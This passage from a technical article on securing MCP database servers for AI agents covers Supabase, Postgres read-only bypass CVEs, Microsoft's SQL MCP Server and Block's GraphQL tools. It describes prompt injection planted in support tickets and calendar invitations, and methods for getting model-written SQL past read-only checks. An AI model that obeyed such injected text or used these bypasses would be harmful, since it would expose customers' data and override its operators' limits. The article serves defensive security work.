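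Supabase's current documentation for the server recommends read-only access to a single project. Both restrictions are optional, and the basic address in the setup instructions includes neither. Developers can also turn off groups of tools. A separate MCP server connects an app's own users through the generated web interface, where the row rules can apply to them.

Another defence is to keep stored text away from the model. In one design in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), the model writes the query and the code to analyse the results but never reads the data, so instructions in a ticket can't reach it. But the agent also can't summarise the tickets or use their contents to choose its next query.

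### Permitted requests and injected text

A row policy limits any query, including one that a model writes after reading malicious text, but only if the agent connects with an identity that the policy covers. The choice of identity therefore determines how much an injected instruction can reach:

| The agent connects as | Data within reach of injected text |
|---|---|
| `service_role` | every row of every table |
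| a support worker | all tickets and orders that the worker may see |
| the customer who wrote the ticket | that customer's own rows |

Developers could instead describe the row limits in the prompt and ask the model to respect them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested this with 298 combinations of questions and user roles. Violation rates ranged from 2% for GPT-5 to 50% for DeepSeek-Coder. Newer models may do better, but a correct policy in the database enforces the limits whether or not the model complies.

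The database has no information about why the agent is making a request, though. Suppose a support worker may read every order and reply to every ticket, and an agent has the same permissions. Someone then files a ticket instructing the agent to include Ben's address in its reply. The row rules allow the agent to read Ben's order and write the reply, because the two SQL statements would look the same if the worker had asked for them.

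The shop can reduce this risk by giving the agent the permissions of the customer whose ticket it is handling. An injected instruction could then disclose only that customer's data, but the agent could not check whether other customers had the same problem. That check would need a separate session with wider access, in which the agent reads order dates and cities but no text written by customers.

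## Read-only modes in Postgres servers for agents

In the Supabase demonstration, a read-only connection would have stopped the agent from copying access tokens into a ticket. Several other MCP servers for Postgres accept any SQL and offer a mode meant to allow only reads. Researchers found requests that bypassed this mode in at least four of them. A server can enforce the restriction by checking the text of the SQL, checking its parsed structure, running it in a read-only transaction, or limiting the privileges of the database account.

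### Injection when the caller writes the SQL

The shop's website would be open to SQL injection if it searched for customers by city like this:

```
"SELECT id FROM customers WHERE city = '" + input + "'"
```

If someone types "Leeds", this works. But a quotation mark in the input ends the city name early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. A parameterized statement prevents this by leaving a gap for the value:

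```
SELECT id FROM customers WHERE city = $1
```

The program sends this text and the city separately. The database parses the command before it fills the gap, so it can only compare the input with city names, whatever the input contains. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, this also saves programmers from error-prone quoting and escaping.

The remedy requires a developer to write the command in advance, but with a tool like `run_sql`, the model writes the whole command. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) points out that a conventional application would never run arbitrary SQL from its users, because that is essentially an injection flaw, but that agents often need more open-ended tools. The server therefore has to decide which code it will run. It can't assume the code reflects the user's wishes, since prompt injection lets an outsider influence what the model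 writes.

### Checking the text

The quickest check tests only how the request begins. ExecuteAutomation's database server has a tool called `read_query`, which accepted any text starting with the word "select". OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-59333, describes two ways around this check. A caller could add a second statement, which the check did not examine, or use a single `SELECT` to call a function that does more than read. For instance, Postgres has built-in administrative functions for ending other users' sessions, and a company's developers may have written functions that change data. Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, used the tool to find a long-running query and stop it. The entry rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10.

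The internet security company Akamai found the same first-word check in a server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database. That server also accepted network requests without a login.

AWS Labs, which publishes open-source tools for Amazon's cloud, uses a much longer check in its Postgres server. The server is read-only unless the person installing it adds an option that allows writes. The sample configuration in AWS Labs' *Amazon Aurora Postgres MCP Server* includes that option, so anyone who copies it unchanged gives the agent write access. In read-only mode, the server searches each request for forbidden commands and functions. The list covers commands that change data or session settings, blocks of procedural code, and functions that pause the database or end sessions.

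AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), published on 4 September, disclosed that the list was incomplete and that a request could modify data despite the read-only mode. An attacker didn't need a login, only a way to put SQL into content that a logged-in user's agent would later submit. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* examined the code changes in the fix and identified several gaps:

- The list blocked the command for changing session settings, but not a built-in function that does the same thing under a longer name.
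- Function names in quotation marks didn't match the search patterns.
- The list omitted a family of functions that connect the database to other machines, which could give an outsider a route into a company's internal network.

The second advisory, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (9 September 2026), describes a flaw with worse consequences. Postgres can export data to another program on the database's host. The server failed to block these exports in read-only mode, so planted text could cause operating-system commands to run on that machine. This was possible only if the customer managed the database host and had connected the agent through a superuser, which is exempt from permission checks, or an account with the right to run programs. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-9193* notes that the PostgreSQL project doesn't consider the export feature a vulnerability, because superusers have full rights by design.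 The feature will therefore remain available to any account with the necessary rights.

AWS fixed both problems in version 1.1.7, which HOL dates to 25 June, ten weeks before the first advisory. The new version has a longer list and handles quotation marks, but it still relies on recognising forbidden text. AWS Labs warns users in its documentation not to treat the check as a security boundary, since a blocklist can't include every dangerous construct. AWS's server for MySQL had a similar flaw, where comments inside a statement could hide it from the check (AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026)).

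A text check can also refuse harmless requests. A simple search for forbidden words would reject a query for support tickets containing the word "delete", because it doesn't distinguish a command from text the user is looking for.

### Parsing the statement

A parser turns the SQL into a tree, much as a GraphQL server does with a query, so the checking code can count the statements and tell commands, function names and quoted text apart. Comments and unusual spacing don't affect the check.

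Crystal DBA's *Postgres MCP Pro* describes a server whose restricted mode parses every request to reject commands that would end the transaction, then runs the request in a read-only transaction. The server also checks function names, but the check skipped functions in the `FROM` clause, where SQL allows a function call in place of a table name. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), which rates the flaw 9.2, a caller could use this gap to read files on the database server. The read-only transaction didn't prevent this because it doesn't block reads.

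Even a complete parse of a query doesn't show what the functions it calls will do. If the model calls `refresh_report`, the parse tree contains the function's name and arguments, but its code is in the database. A server can allow only functions that a developer has reviewed, but it will then refuse many harmless ones. The review also becomes outdated if somebody changes a function later.

### Ending a read-only transaction

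A transaction is a group of database operations that succeed or fail together. When a program opens one as read-only, Postgres blocks the operations listed in PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, including inserting, updating and deleting rows in ordinary tables, creating or dropping tables, and changing permissions. Postgres checks each operation just before running it, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. If `refresh_report` tries to delete rows, the deletion fails.

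However, Postgres defines "read-only" narrowly. Its documentation calls this a "high-level notion" that doesn't prevent all writes to disk. A read-only transaction blocks loading data into an ordinary table but allows exporting data, because an export leaves the table unchanged. It therefore wouldn't have prevented the exports in AWS's second advisory. It also allows a caller to end another user's session.

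Anthropic's reference MCP server for Postgres relied entirely on a read-only transaction to prevent writes. For each tool call, it opened a transaction, ran the model's SQL and then rolled it back. Datadog Security Labs found that the server accepted several statements in one string, so the model's text could include the command that closes a transaction. Postgres enforced the read-only rule correctly until that command ran, but any statements after it ran with all the privileges of the database account.

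The fix was to send the SQL as a prepared statement, which can contain only one command. Parameterized statements have the same restriction, which PostgreSQL's documentation describes as an extra defence against injection. Parameters can't separate code from data here, but the one-command limit is still useful.

A researcher had reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog, unaware of this, reported it again in April 2025 and supplied a patch. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, released a fix on the day it received the patch. Anthropic corrected its source code and archived the server on 29 May, but left the vulnerable package available for download. In August 2025 people were still downloading that package about 21,000 times a week.

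### The privileges of the account

In both advisories for the Postgres server, AWS calls a dedicated database role with minimal privileges "the strongest control". Postgres checks the role's privileges for each operation, so a request that gets past the server's list still can't exceed them. With the second flaw, for example, the planted statement could run programs through a superuser account but would fail through an ordinary one.

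A role for the shop's agent, adapted from AWS Labs' example, might look like this:

```
CREATE ROLE agent_reader WITH LOGIN PASSWORD 'change-me' NOSUPERUSER;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO agent_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, products TO agent_reader;
ALTER ROLE agent_reader SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

The role can connect, find the tables and read two of them, but it has no permission to change either. The last line makes its transactions read-only by default, but a caller can override this, so the setting protects better against accidents than against attacks.

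AWS recommends minimal privileges, but the read-only role in AWS Labs' own example lets the agent read every table in the main schema, including tables that developers create later. If someone adds a table of access tokens next month, the agent can read it immediately. In 2026, Supabase stopped automatically exposing new tables through its web interface to avoid a similar problem.

A role with only `SELECT` rights may still be able to write data by calling a function that runs with its creator's privileges. By default, Postgres lets every role call any new function.

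The table below compares the four checks for single-statement requests. It assumes that the parser works correctly and allows only reviewed functions, and that the account has the privileges of `agent_reader`.

| Request | First word must be "select" | Full parse | Read-only transaction | Account privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all orders | stops it | stops it | stops it | stop it |
| Call a function that deletes orders | allows it | stops it | stops it | stop it, unless the function runs with its creator's privileges |
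| End another user's session | allows it | stops it | allows it | stop it if that user has a different account |
| Read a file on the database server | allows it | stops it | allows it | stop it |
| Export data to a program | stops it | stops it | allows it | stop it |
| Read every customer's address | allows it | allows it | allows it | stop it, because the role can't read `customers` |

The parser does well here partly because we assume it works correctly. Postgres MCP Pro parsed its requests, but a caller could still read files. Account privileges don't depend on anyone anticipating each form of a request, and only they stop the last request, which is an ordinary read. They work best with a read-only transaction limited to one statement, which blocks the indirect deletion in the second row.

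None of this prevents the agent from disclosing data it is allowed to read, or from running a slow query. The reference server also reused connections across callers, and Datadog Security Labs showed that one caller could set a connection's time limit so low that other users' queries failed. Reducing the account's privileges doesn't fix this, because ordinary accounts can change such settings. The patched version therefore discards the connection after every call.

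### Why developers avoid separate accounts

Server developers put a lot of work into controls that seem weaker than a read-only database account. Crystal DBA's explanation is that such an account is a good approach but many people find it cumbersome. Someone has to create the account, choose which tables it can read and store another password. Using the app's existing account takes no extra work, but that account can usually write.

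In *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*, Arye (2025) made the same complaint to PostgreSQL's developers and proposed a connection that stays read-only until it closes. Arye argued that the restriction belongs in the connection settings because a model may write an agent's SQL but usually doesn't write those settings. In March 2026 Bruce Momjian, a long-standing PostgreSQL developer, agreed that MCP made the feature more urgent and thought the database should have it by default.

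Peter Eisentraut, another developer, objected that read-only mode is "a transaction property, not an access control system" and preferred to improve the existing permissions if they were inadequate. Andres Freund replied that permissions couldn't meet every need. An administrator preparing to switch to a backup server may want to stop all writes for a few minutes, and using permissions alone would mean revoking many of them and then restoring them. Andrei Lepikhov wrote a small extension that locks a session in read-only mode, even for a superuser.

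Eisentraut's distinction matters for agents. A locked session would have prevented the flaw in the reference server, because the caller couldn't have switched writes back on. But the agent could still read every table open to the account, so a company that used the lock instead of setting up a separate role would leave its private tables exposed.

### Injection through structured parameters

A server can also have injection flaws in parameters that aren't supposed to contain SQL. Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool and found one such flaw in the server for Apache Doris, another analytics database. Its `exec_query` tool takes a query and a database name. The server validated the query but not the name, which it added to the front of the SQL as plain text. A caller could put SQL in the name, and the validator examined only the first part of the combined text.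 The project released a patch on 30 December 2025.

The flaw may be more common than this one case suggests. Vivek (2026), whose company sells a competing product, reports in *MCP Servers for SQL* that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand got around the read-only modes of 14 servers. According to Vivek, some of these servers pasted tool arguments directly into SQL.

Query parameters, the old remedy for SQL injection, also work for most tool arguments. The code behind `list_unshipped_orders` can pass the limit to the database as a parameter, because a developer has already written the rest of the statement. But GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) warns that some parts of a SQL query can't be parameters. The usual examples are the names of databases, tables and columns, so a parameter alone could not have solved the Doris server's problem. The server could have compared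 the name with a list of existing databases and refused anything else. A developer can write that check in a few lines and test it completely, which isn't possible for a tool that accepts any SQL.

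## Microsoft's refusal of model-written SQL

Microsoft's SQL MCP Server accepts no SQL from the model, whereas the Postgres servers described above accept it and then try to keep it harmless. With Microsoft's server, the model names a table and lists the fields, conditions and sort order, and fixed code turns that list into a query.

The server is part of Data API builder, a free, open-source program that generates REST and GraphQL interfaces for a database from a configuration file. Data API builder became generally available in May 2024, and Microsoft released version 1.7, the first stable version with MCP tools, on 4 March 2026.

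### From a question to rows

Suppose the shop's agent needs the 20 oldest unshipped orders with each customer's city. The server's reading tool works on one table or view at a time and can't join tables, so a developer first creates a view that includes the city with each order, then lists it in the configuration file as `Orders`. Microsoft calls any table, view or stored procedure (a routine saved in the database) listed this way an entity.

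The agent starts by calling `describe_entities`. The server answers from its configuration, without querying the database, and includes only what the agent's role may use:

```
{
  "name": "Orders",
  "description": "Customer orders, with the customer's city",
  "fields": [
    { "name": "status",
      "description": "One of: unshipped, shipped, cancelled" },
    ... and 4 more fields
  ],
  "operations": ["read_records"]
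}
```

The model uses this description to write a call to `read_records`:

```
{
  "entity": "Orders",
  "select": "id,city",
  "filter": "status eq 'unshipped'",
  "orderby": ["created_at asc"],
  "first": 20
}
```

The server checks that the role may read this entity and these fields, and adds any row policies that apply. It then builds the SQL. Following the pattern of an example in Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL?* (2026), the result would look like this:

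```
SELECT TOP (20) [id], [city]
FROM [dbo].[OrdersWithCity]
WHERE [status] = @param0
ORDER BY [created_at] ASC;
```

The word "unshipped" is passed separately as a parameter, so the old defense against SQL injection works again. The database runs the statement, and the server returns the rows, with a cursor for the next page if there are more.

The model depends heavily on the developer's descriptions. The list of valid statuses keeps it from making the earlier mistake of counting cancelled orders as unshipped. But field descriptions are optional, and without them the model sees only the names of entities and has to guess the columns. Microsoft's *Use SQL MCP Server with local models* warns that a server set up like this "technically works but is functionally unusable".

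### Seven tools and their switches

The current version has seven tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `describe_entities` | lists the entities, fields and operations open to the role |
| `read_records` | reads rows from one table or view |
| `aggregate_records` | counts, sums or averages rows, or finds the highest or lowest value |
| `create_record` | adds a row |
| `update_record` | changes one row, identified by its key |
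| `delete_record` | removes one row, identified by its key |
| `execute_entity` | runs a stored procedure |

An update must include a row's key, so the agent can't mark every order as shipped by leaving out a condition, as it could in SQL. The number of tools also stays the same however many tables the database has, which Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes as a way to save context.

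An administrator can restrict agents at several levels. Switching off a tool removes it from every agent's list, and excluding an entity blocks agents from it even if apps still use it over REST. For each role, the administrator chooses which operations are allowed on an entity and which fields are visible. Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server* shows a role that can read a product's price but not its cost. The tool switches apply to the whole server, so an administrator must use role permissions to forbid deletion only for orders.

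The defaults are much looser than this suggests. All seven tools are on by default, and agents can access every listed entity unless someone excludes it. The sample configuration in Microsoft's launch post allows anonymous callers every operation on the customer table, so anyone who copies it unchanged lets strangers delete customer records. Microsoft's *What's new in Data API builder version 2.0 (March 2026)* (2026) also describes automatic configuration, which exposes all tables whose names match a pattern. The matching runs again at each start, so new tables can become readable without review, as with AWS Labs' sample role.

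The same release can pass the user's identity to a Microsoft SQL database, so the database applies its row-level access rules to that person instead of to a shared account. Administrators have to turn this on and give up caching.

### Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft's main argument is that model-written SQL can return wrong answers that nobody notices. A language model can write different SQL each time someone asks the same question, and the complex queries users most want help with are the most likely to contain subtle errors. A query with a missing condition still runs and returns a plausible number. Jerry Nixon, the program manager who wrote the post, would rather an agent dropped a table, because people would at least notice and restore a backup.

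Nixon calls model-written SQL "the SQL injection of the agentic age" and argues that generated queries can overload a shared database, that nobody can test them all in advance, and that it is unclear who is responsible when one is wrong. Nixon also rejects having users approve each query, since they would need to know both SQL and the company's data.

Microsoft defines deterministic as "the same input always produces the same output", and its query builder meets that definition in that the same tool call always produces the same SQL. But the user's input is a question, which the model still has to turn into a call. A SQL statement is just as repeatable once the model has written it. Whether the model writes a tool call or SQL, the variation comes from how it interprets the question. SQL MCP Server reduces how much the model has to decide.

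Microsoft's own examples show what can still go wrong. Microsoft's *What questions will you ask your data agent?* (2026), published on 2 March 2026, asks for the most important customer by revenue "over the past 12 months". The tool call beneath it has this filter:

```
isActive eq true and orderDate ge 2025-01-01
```

That covers 14 months. The server translates the filter faithfully into SQL, and a customer who bought heavily in January 2025 and little since could rank first, with nothing in the result to show the mistake.

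JerryNixon's *add aggregate_records DML tool to MCP server* includes another example, a question about which categories of discontinued products had revenue between $500 and $10,000. The call sums `unitPrice`, the price of one unit of each product. Revenue also depends on how many units the company sold, so the call returns a total of unit prices instead of revenue. The tool can't multiply two fields or look up sales in another table, and a model that is expected to answer may sum the closest available field instead.

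Fixed query building does prevent some serious errors. A model writing SQL might join orders to order items and then add up the order totals, which counts an order with three items three times. With SQL MCP Server, a developer writes the join once, in a view, and can test it. The model also can't send a second statement or call an arbitrary database function.

The argument about load is weaker. Nixon points out that databases are fast when an index matches the conditions in a recurring query, and that indexes can't be matched to queries this way if every query is different. But `read_records` also lets the model choose its own filter and sort order, including on a field without an index.

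### Counting 50,000 orders

Version 1.7 had no `aggregate_records`. According to Microsoft's guide to local models, the model had to read all the matching rows to answer any question that needed a count or a total.

Suppose the shop has 50,000 orders and a manager asks how many came from each region. In version 1.7 the agent can request just the `region` field, but it still needs one row per order. Microsoft's *Limiting page size* gives a default of 100 rows per page, so the agent makes 500 calls, passing the cursor from each response to the next call. A row like `{"region":"North"}` takes roughly 8 tokens, so the whole table takes about 400,000. If each page stays in the context, the model processes all the earlier pages again on every call, for a total of about 100 million tokens, though caching makes much of this cheaper.

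The agent could ask for a bigger page, since the default maximum is 100,000 rows. That saves calls, but all 50,000 rows still enter the context. Unless the model can pass them to a program, it has to tally them itself, and a small mistake would be hard to spot.

In version 2.0 the agent sends one call:

```
{
  "entity": "Orders",
  "function": "count",
  "field": "*",
  "groupby": ["region"]
}
```

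The server turns it into a `GROUP BY` query, and the database does the counting. With five regions, the two versions compare like this:

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls at the default page size | 500 | 1 |
| Rows sent to the model | 50,000 | 5 |
| Tokens in those rows, roughly | 400,000 | under 100 |
| Who counts | the model | the database |

The narrower interface also exposed more data, because the agent had to read individual orders to produce five totals. If it did not limit its request to the one field it needed, it would load everything else its role could see, including any customer-written text, which could carry a prompt injection.

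Developers using version 1.7 could work around this by creating a view that already contained the counts, or a stored procedure that returned them. The manager's question would then have taken one call, but someone had to anticipate it. Microsoft released the first stable 2.0 version on 28 May 2026, 12 weeks after 1.7. DreamFactory, which sells a similar product, also added an aggregation tool to its MCP server in a later release.

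### A small query language

Microsoft describes these tools as a typed interface, but their parameters correspond closely to the parts of a SQL query:

| Parameter | SQL equivalent |
|---|---|
| `select` | the list of columns |
| `filter` | `WHERE` |
| `function` and `field` | `COUNT`, `SUM`, `AVG`, `MIN`, `MAX` |
| `distinct` | `DISTINCT` |
| `groupby` | `GROUP BY` |
| `having` | `HAVING` |
| `orderby` | `ORDER BY` |
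| `first` | `TOP` or `LIMIT` |

The filter is a language in its own right. Its declared type is a string, and the string contains an expression in the style of OData, a standard for querying data through web addresses. One of Microsoft's examples is:

```
isActive eq true and customerType eq 'Retail'
  and (region eq 'Midwest' or region eq 'Southwest')
```

The server has to parse the brackets, "and" and "or" in this expression, much as a database parses a `WHERE` clause. `read_records` is therefore much less restricted than a narrow typed tool like `list_unshipped_orders(limit: 20)`, whose only parameter is a number. Administrators also face some of the risks of a query language, and HackerOne's leaks are a good reason to test that a role can't filter, sort or group by a field it can't read.

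The language still has no joins, subqueries or arithmetic between fields. The `groupby` parameter accepts only field names, so an agent can't group orders by month unless the entity has a month field. Each aggregation call applies one function, so an agent has to make two calls to get both the number of orders and their average value. Microsoft recommends views and precomputed fields for such cases, so developers write the missing operations in SQL.

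Data API builder already has a richer language in its GraphQL interface, which can follow relationships between tables. The design proposal for `aggregate_records` reuses that interface's aggregation code. Even so, InfoQ (2025) reported that developers on social networks considered Data API builder suitable only for prototypes and simple scenarios. Their comments predate its MCP tools, but products in this position usually face pressure to add parameters. Each added parameter would let the tools answer more questions, but would also give the model another choice it could get wrong.

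Version 2.0 also lets a developer register a stored procedure as a tool with its own name and parameters. A call such as `top_customer(months: 12)` would calculate the start date inside the procedure, so the model couldn't repeat the 14-month mistake. The model could still pass the wrong number of months, but that error would be much easier to see in a log.

### How accurate is model-written SQL?

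The case for letting models write SQL is that a company can't foresee every question it will have, and that models have become much better at writing SQL. Unlike Microsoft, Oracle offers model-generated SQL alongside its own MCP server. The payments company Block also lets agents query calendars with SQL.

Early results on realistic databases supported Microsoft's view. The *Spider 2.0* benchmark consists of questions about large company-style databases. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization for Multi-Agent Natural Language to Code* (2026) cites scores of only 17–21% for leading models on this benchmark, compared with 91% on the simpler original Spider. By May 2026, however, the best system scored 90.31% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a 547-question version of the benchmark, according to XLANG Lab, which runs it.

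The top entries are mostly specialised systems. Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* ranks models on another version of the benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 5 scores 50.6% and GPT-5.4-Mini 26.7%. The two versions aren't directly comparable, and Interfaze sells the model at the top of its ranking, but a developer who simply gives a general model a `run_sql` tool shouldn't expect 90%.

BIRD, an older benchmark, has more than 12,500 questions about 95 databases. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported scores of 80.04% for Google's specialised system, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Human data engineers and students scored 92.96%, according to BIRD.

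These percentages are less precise than they look. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the 498 BIRD questions they examined and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public answers. When they corrected a set of BIRD questions, systems' scores changed by −7% to +31%, and some systems moved up or down nine places in the rankings. A model that scores 73% may therefore be right more often than that, and one that scores 90% may be matching some incorrect reference answers.

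The errors also show that people who write SQL for a benchmark often get it wrong, so views and stored procedures written by developers need checking too. *BIRD-INTERACT* points out that real users ask ambiguous questions and change their minds partway through, difficulties that benchmarks leave out. Typed tools don't solve this, since "our most important customer" is as vague in a `read_records` call as it is in SQL.

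Microsoft's posts argue against generated SQL without measuring it, and they include no figures for how often a model chooses the right entity and filter in SQL MCP Server. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the same model through both interfaces, and count both the wrong answers and the questions that could not be answered through each. SQL would probably do better on questions that need a join no developer had foreseen, and the typed tools on those for which a developer had already prepared the right view.

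Microsoft does accept generated SQL for software development and data exploration, where a person stays in control and can tolerate a mistake. An analyst at the shop who wants to know whether late orders cluster in certain cities can read the query, notice an odd total and try again. If an agent uses the same query to decide which customers get a refund, the shop may not find the mistake until it has paid the refunds.

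## Block's move from thirty tools to two GraphQL tools

Microsoft gives models typed parameters and leaves the query writing to fixed code. The payments company Block instead lets models write the queries for Linear, an issue tracker where teams record bugs and planned work as "issues" and assign them to people. Block has built more than 60 MCP servers for its own staff. In a playbook on designing them, it describes replacing its Linear server's more than 30 narrow tools with two that accept GraphQL. Block could make this change easily because Linear's public interface is already GraphQL, the same one Linear uses for its own apps, according to Linear's *Getting started*.

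### What is Bob working on?

In the first version, most tools were thin wrappers around a single GraphQL query. For example, one fetched an issue and another fetched its labels. Block's example question is which issues bob@example.com is working on, and answering it took 4 to 6 calls, depending on how many teams Bob belonged to. Block doesn't list the calls, but a likely sequence is one to find Bob, one to list his teams, and one per team to fetch its issues. That would take 4 calls for two teams and 6 for four.

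The number of tools was also a problem. Block's open-source agent, goose, works best with fewer than 25 tools across all connected services, according to goose's *Managing Tool Permissions*. The Linear server alone had more than that.

The second version grouped the tools for reading. For example, one tool now covered everything about an issue:

```
get_issue_info(issue_id, info_category)
```

The category could be `details`, `comments`, `labels`, `subscribers`, `parent`, `branch_name` or `children`. The model had fewer tools to choose from, but each call still returned one category for one issue, so the question about Bob took as many calls as before.

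The third version has only `execute_readonly_query` and `execute_mutation_query`, and the model writes the GraphQL for both. It can now find Bob's issues with one query, shortened here from Block's example:

```
query ($email: String!) {
  issues(filter: { assignee: { email: { eq: $email } } }) {
    nodes { title project { name } }
  }
}
```

To write a query, the model needs to know Linear's schema, so Block added the schema and some example queries to the model's instructions. Block suggests moving a large schema to a separate tool that the model calls once per session. It doesn't give the schema's size, so it's unclear whether switching to two tools saved any context. Linear's own MCP server has 23 narrow tools, whose definitions take up 17,300 tokens according to Lea's *The Linear Team Made a Good MCP*. A full schema could easily be longer, although model providers charge less for text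 that stays the same at the start of every prompt.

The query also doesn't quite answer the question. It doesn't filter issues by status, so the results can include work that Bob has already finished. Linear returns long lists in pages, and the query doesn't check for a second page. The model could fix both problems with a few more words, but nothing in the response would prompt it to.

Block's comparison is a little unfair to narrow tools, because Block's first set of tools suited this question badly. Much of the saving came from filtering by assignee across all teams at once, which the `list_issues` tool on Linear's own server can also do. An agent using that server needs about two calls, one to find Bob's ID and one to list his issues. If the tool accepted an email address, the agent would need only one. The stronger argument for GraphQL is that it also handles questions no developer planned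 for, such as which of Bob's issues belong to projects that someone else leads.

### Calendars as SQL tables

Block's Google Calendar server changed in a similar way. The first version had four tools that mirrored Google's endpoints for listing calendars, listing events, looking up a time zone and finding free and busy periods. According to Block, an agent couldn't use them to count last month's meetings, and finding a time for three people took a chain of calls followed by some analysis.

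The second version copies calendar events into DuckDB, a small SQL database that runs inside another program. Its `query_database` tool accepts any SQL, so the model can count meetings with an ordinary query. For harder tasks, Block's developers wrote macros, which are saved pieces of SQL that the model calls by name. To find times when three people are free, the model calls the `free_slots` macro with their email addresses, a start and an end. The server therefore combines a general query language for unforeseen questions with something close to a narrow typed tool for a common one.

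The model still has to choose the dates. Block's example is a request for one-hour slots "this week". The query covers Tuesday 13 May to Saturday 17 May 2025 but doesn't specify a slot length. Unless the macro excludes weekends and short gaps, the agent could propose a ten-minute slot on Saturday.

SQL is much less dangerous here because it runs on a copy. A mistaken `DELETE` would remove events from the DuckDB tables and make later answers wrong, but it wouldn't cancel any meetings unless the server also sent changes back to Google, and Block doesn't describe it doing so. Linear's mutation tool, by contrast, acts on the live service.

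### Evidence from inside one company

The fall from 4–6 calls to one shows only that the agent makes fewer requests. Block published no error rates for any version of either server, so we don't know how often the model wrote an invalid query, or a valid one that answered a different question. For the Linear tools, Block also hasn't described any limits on query complexity or reported any incidents. The playbook gives general advice on checking the size of a tool's output before returning it, but doesn't say whether the Linear server does this.

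A security exercise offers indirect evidence about accuracy. *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes how Block's security team sent employees calendar invitations containing hidden instructions for goose. After about five days, none had worked, partly because Block had released a full update of the calendar server, which often requested invalid date ranges and so missed the planted text. Block doesn't say whether this was the SQL version. A server that requests invalid date ranges will also miss real meetings, and the employee may not notice.

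The playbook also dates from when Claude 3.7 was current. Block considered it hard for models to chain 20 tool calls, which was a good reason to reduce steps. Current models often complete much longer tasks, so reducing calls now matters more for speed and cost than for whether the agent can finish.

All users of these servers are employees. According to Glama's *From Experiment to Enterprise* (2025), Block installs goose on every company laptop and allows only MCP servers on an internal list. The company knows its users and can help them if something goes wrong. A business that offered the same two tools to its customers would also have to handle queries from strangers.

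### One level of risk per tool

Block advises developers to give each tool a single level of risk, either read-only or able to make changes, because goose applies permissions per tool. A user can set each tool to "Always Allow", "Ask Before" or "Never Allow".

With Block's two tools, the user can set `execute_readonly_query` to "Always Allow" and `execute_mutation_query` to "Ask Before". If the user asks the agent to find Bob's overdue issues and move them to next week, the agent reads the issues immediately, and goose asks for approval before the agent changes them. With a single `run_graphql` tool, the user would have to either approve every lookup or let the agent change anything without asking.

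However, this protects only users who turn approvals on. By default, goose runs in autonomous mode, where it can make changes without asking. Users can set permissions for individual tools only in the manual and smart approval modes. Smart approval relies on a language model to judge which tools write data. The documentation calls this judgement a best effort, and it is easier when a tool never writes.

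The split also depends on the read tool rejecting mutations. In the tool's published description, Block tells the model to supply a read-only query, but Block did not publish the tool's code. If the code forwards whatever it receives to Linear, the model can send a mutation through the tool that the user has approved for every call, much as GitLab's search endpoint once accepted mutations.

This is much easier to prevent than in the Postgres servers, because a service that follows the GraphQL specification changes data only in mutations. The tool can parse the request and refuse it if the operation isn't a query. Block could also give the read tool its own access token. Linear's *OAuth 2.0 authentication* lists a `read` permission, and Linear should refuse a mutation that gets past the tool if the token has only that permission. Linear's own MCP server also has a separate read-only address,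 according to LiteLLM's *Linear MCP server*.

### One permission for every change

A mutation tool is safer than a tool that accepts SQL writes, because a SQL write with a missing `WHERE` clause can change every row. With `issueUpdate`, the model has to specify an issue, and it can change only the fields that Linear's developers included in the mutation's input. Linear's code also runs on every mutation and, for example, gives a new issue a suitable status if the caller doesn't provide one.

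This protection depends on the schema. Hasura generates GraphQL interfaces from databases, and its *Multiple Mutations in a Request* includes an example that deletes all of an author's articles in one request. The mutation is typed, but its effect is much like that of a SQL `DELETE`.

Linear's mutations also differ greatly in how much harm they can do. Adding a comment is trivial, while deleting an issue moves it to the trash, according to BlinkOps' *Delete Issue*. Deleting a project is permanent, according to the pkg.go.dev documentation for one Linear client library. With narrow tools, a goose user could always allow comments and never allow deletions. But `execute_mutation_query` has one setting for both, so a user who chooses "Always Allow" because they are tired of approving comments also approves the deletion of projects.

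Block acknowledges a trade-off between having fewer tools and keeping permissions simple to manage. In a discussion on DEV Community, its head of AI tools said that goose users can set permissions for each tool, but another participant wanted control over a tool's arguments, such as permission to read only work emails. A mutation tool needs this kind of control because the mutation's name is inside an argument. GitLab's agent platform sorts tools into three categories instead of two, with deletion separate from other changes, according to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*. Block could do the same by adding a third GraphQL tool for deletions.

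One request can also contain several mutations:

```
mutation AddComment {
  a: commentCreate(input: {
    issueId: "SHOP-9", body: "Replaces SHOP-12"
  }) { success }
  b: issueDelete(id: "SHOP-12") { success }
  c: projectDelete(id: "old-website") { success }
}
```

The model chose the name `AddComment`, which has no effect on what the request does. The request is one tool call, so the user gets one approval prompt for a comment and two deletions. A user who reads only the first few lines may miss the last change.

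If the third mutation fails, the comment and the first deletion normally remain. Linear warns developers that a partly successful request can still return an HTTP success code. If the agent notices the error and resends the whole request, it may post the comment twice. Some servers prevent such partial changes. Hasura normally runs all the mutations in a request as one database transaction and undoes them if any fails, but it can't do so when the request also involves an outside service.

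### Allowing only listed mutations

A safer version of Block's design would leave the read tool alone and restrict the mutation tool to a short list. The list also names the inputs that the model may set:

| Mutation | Permitted inputs |
|---|---|
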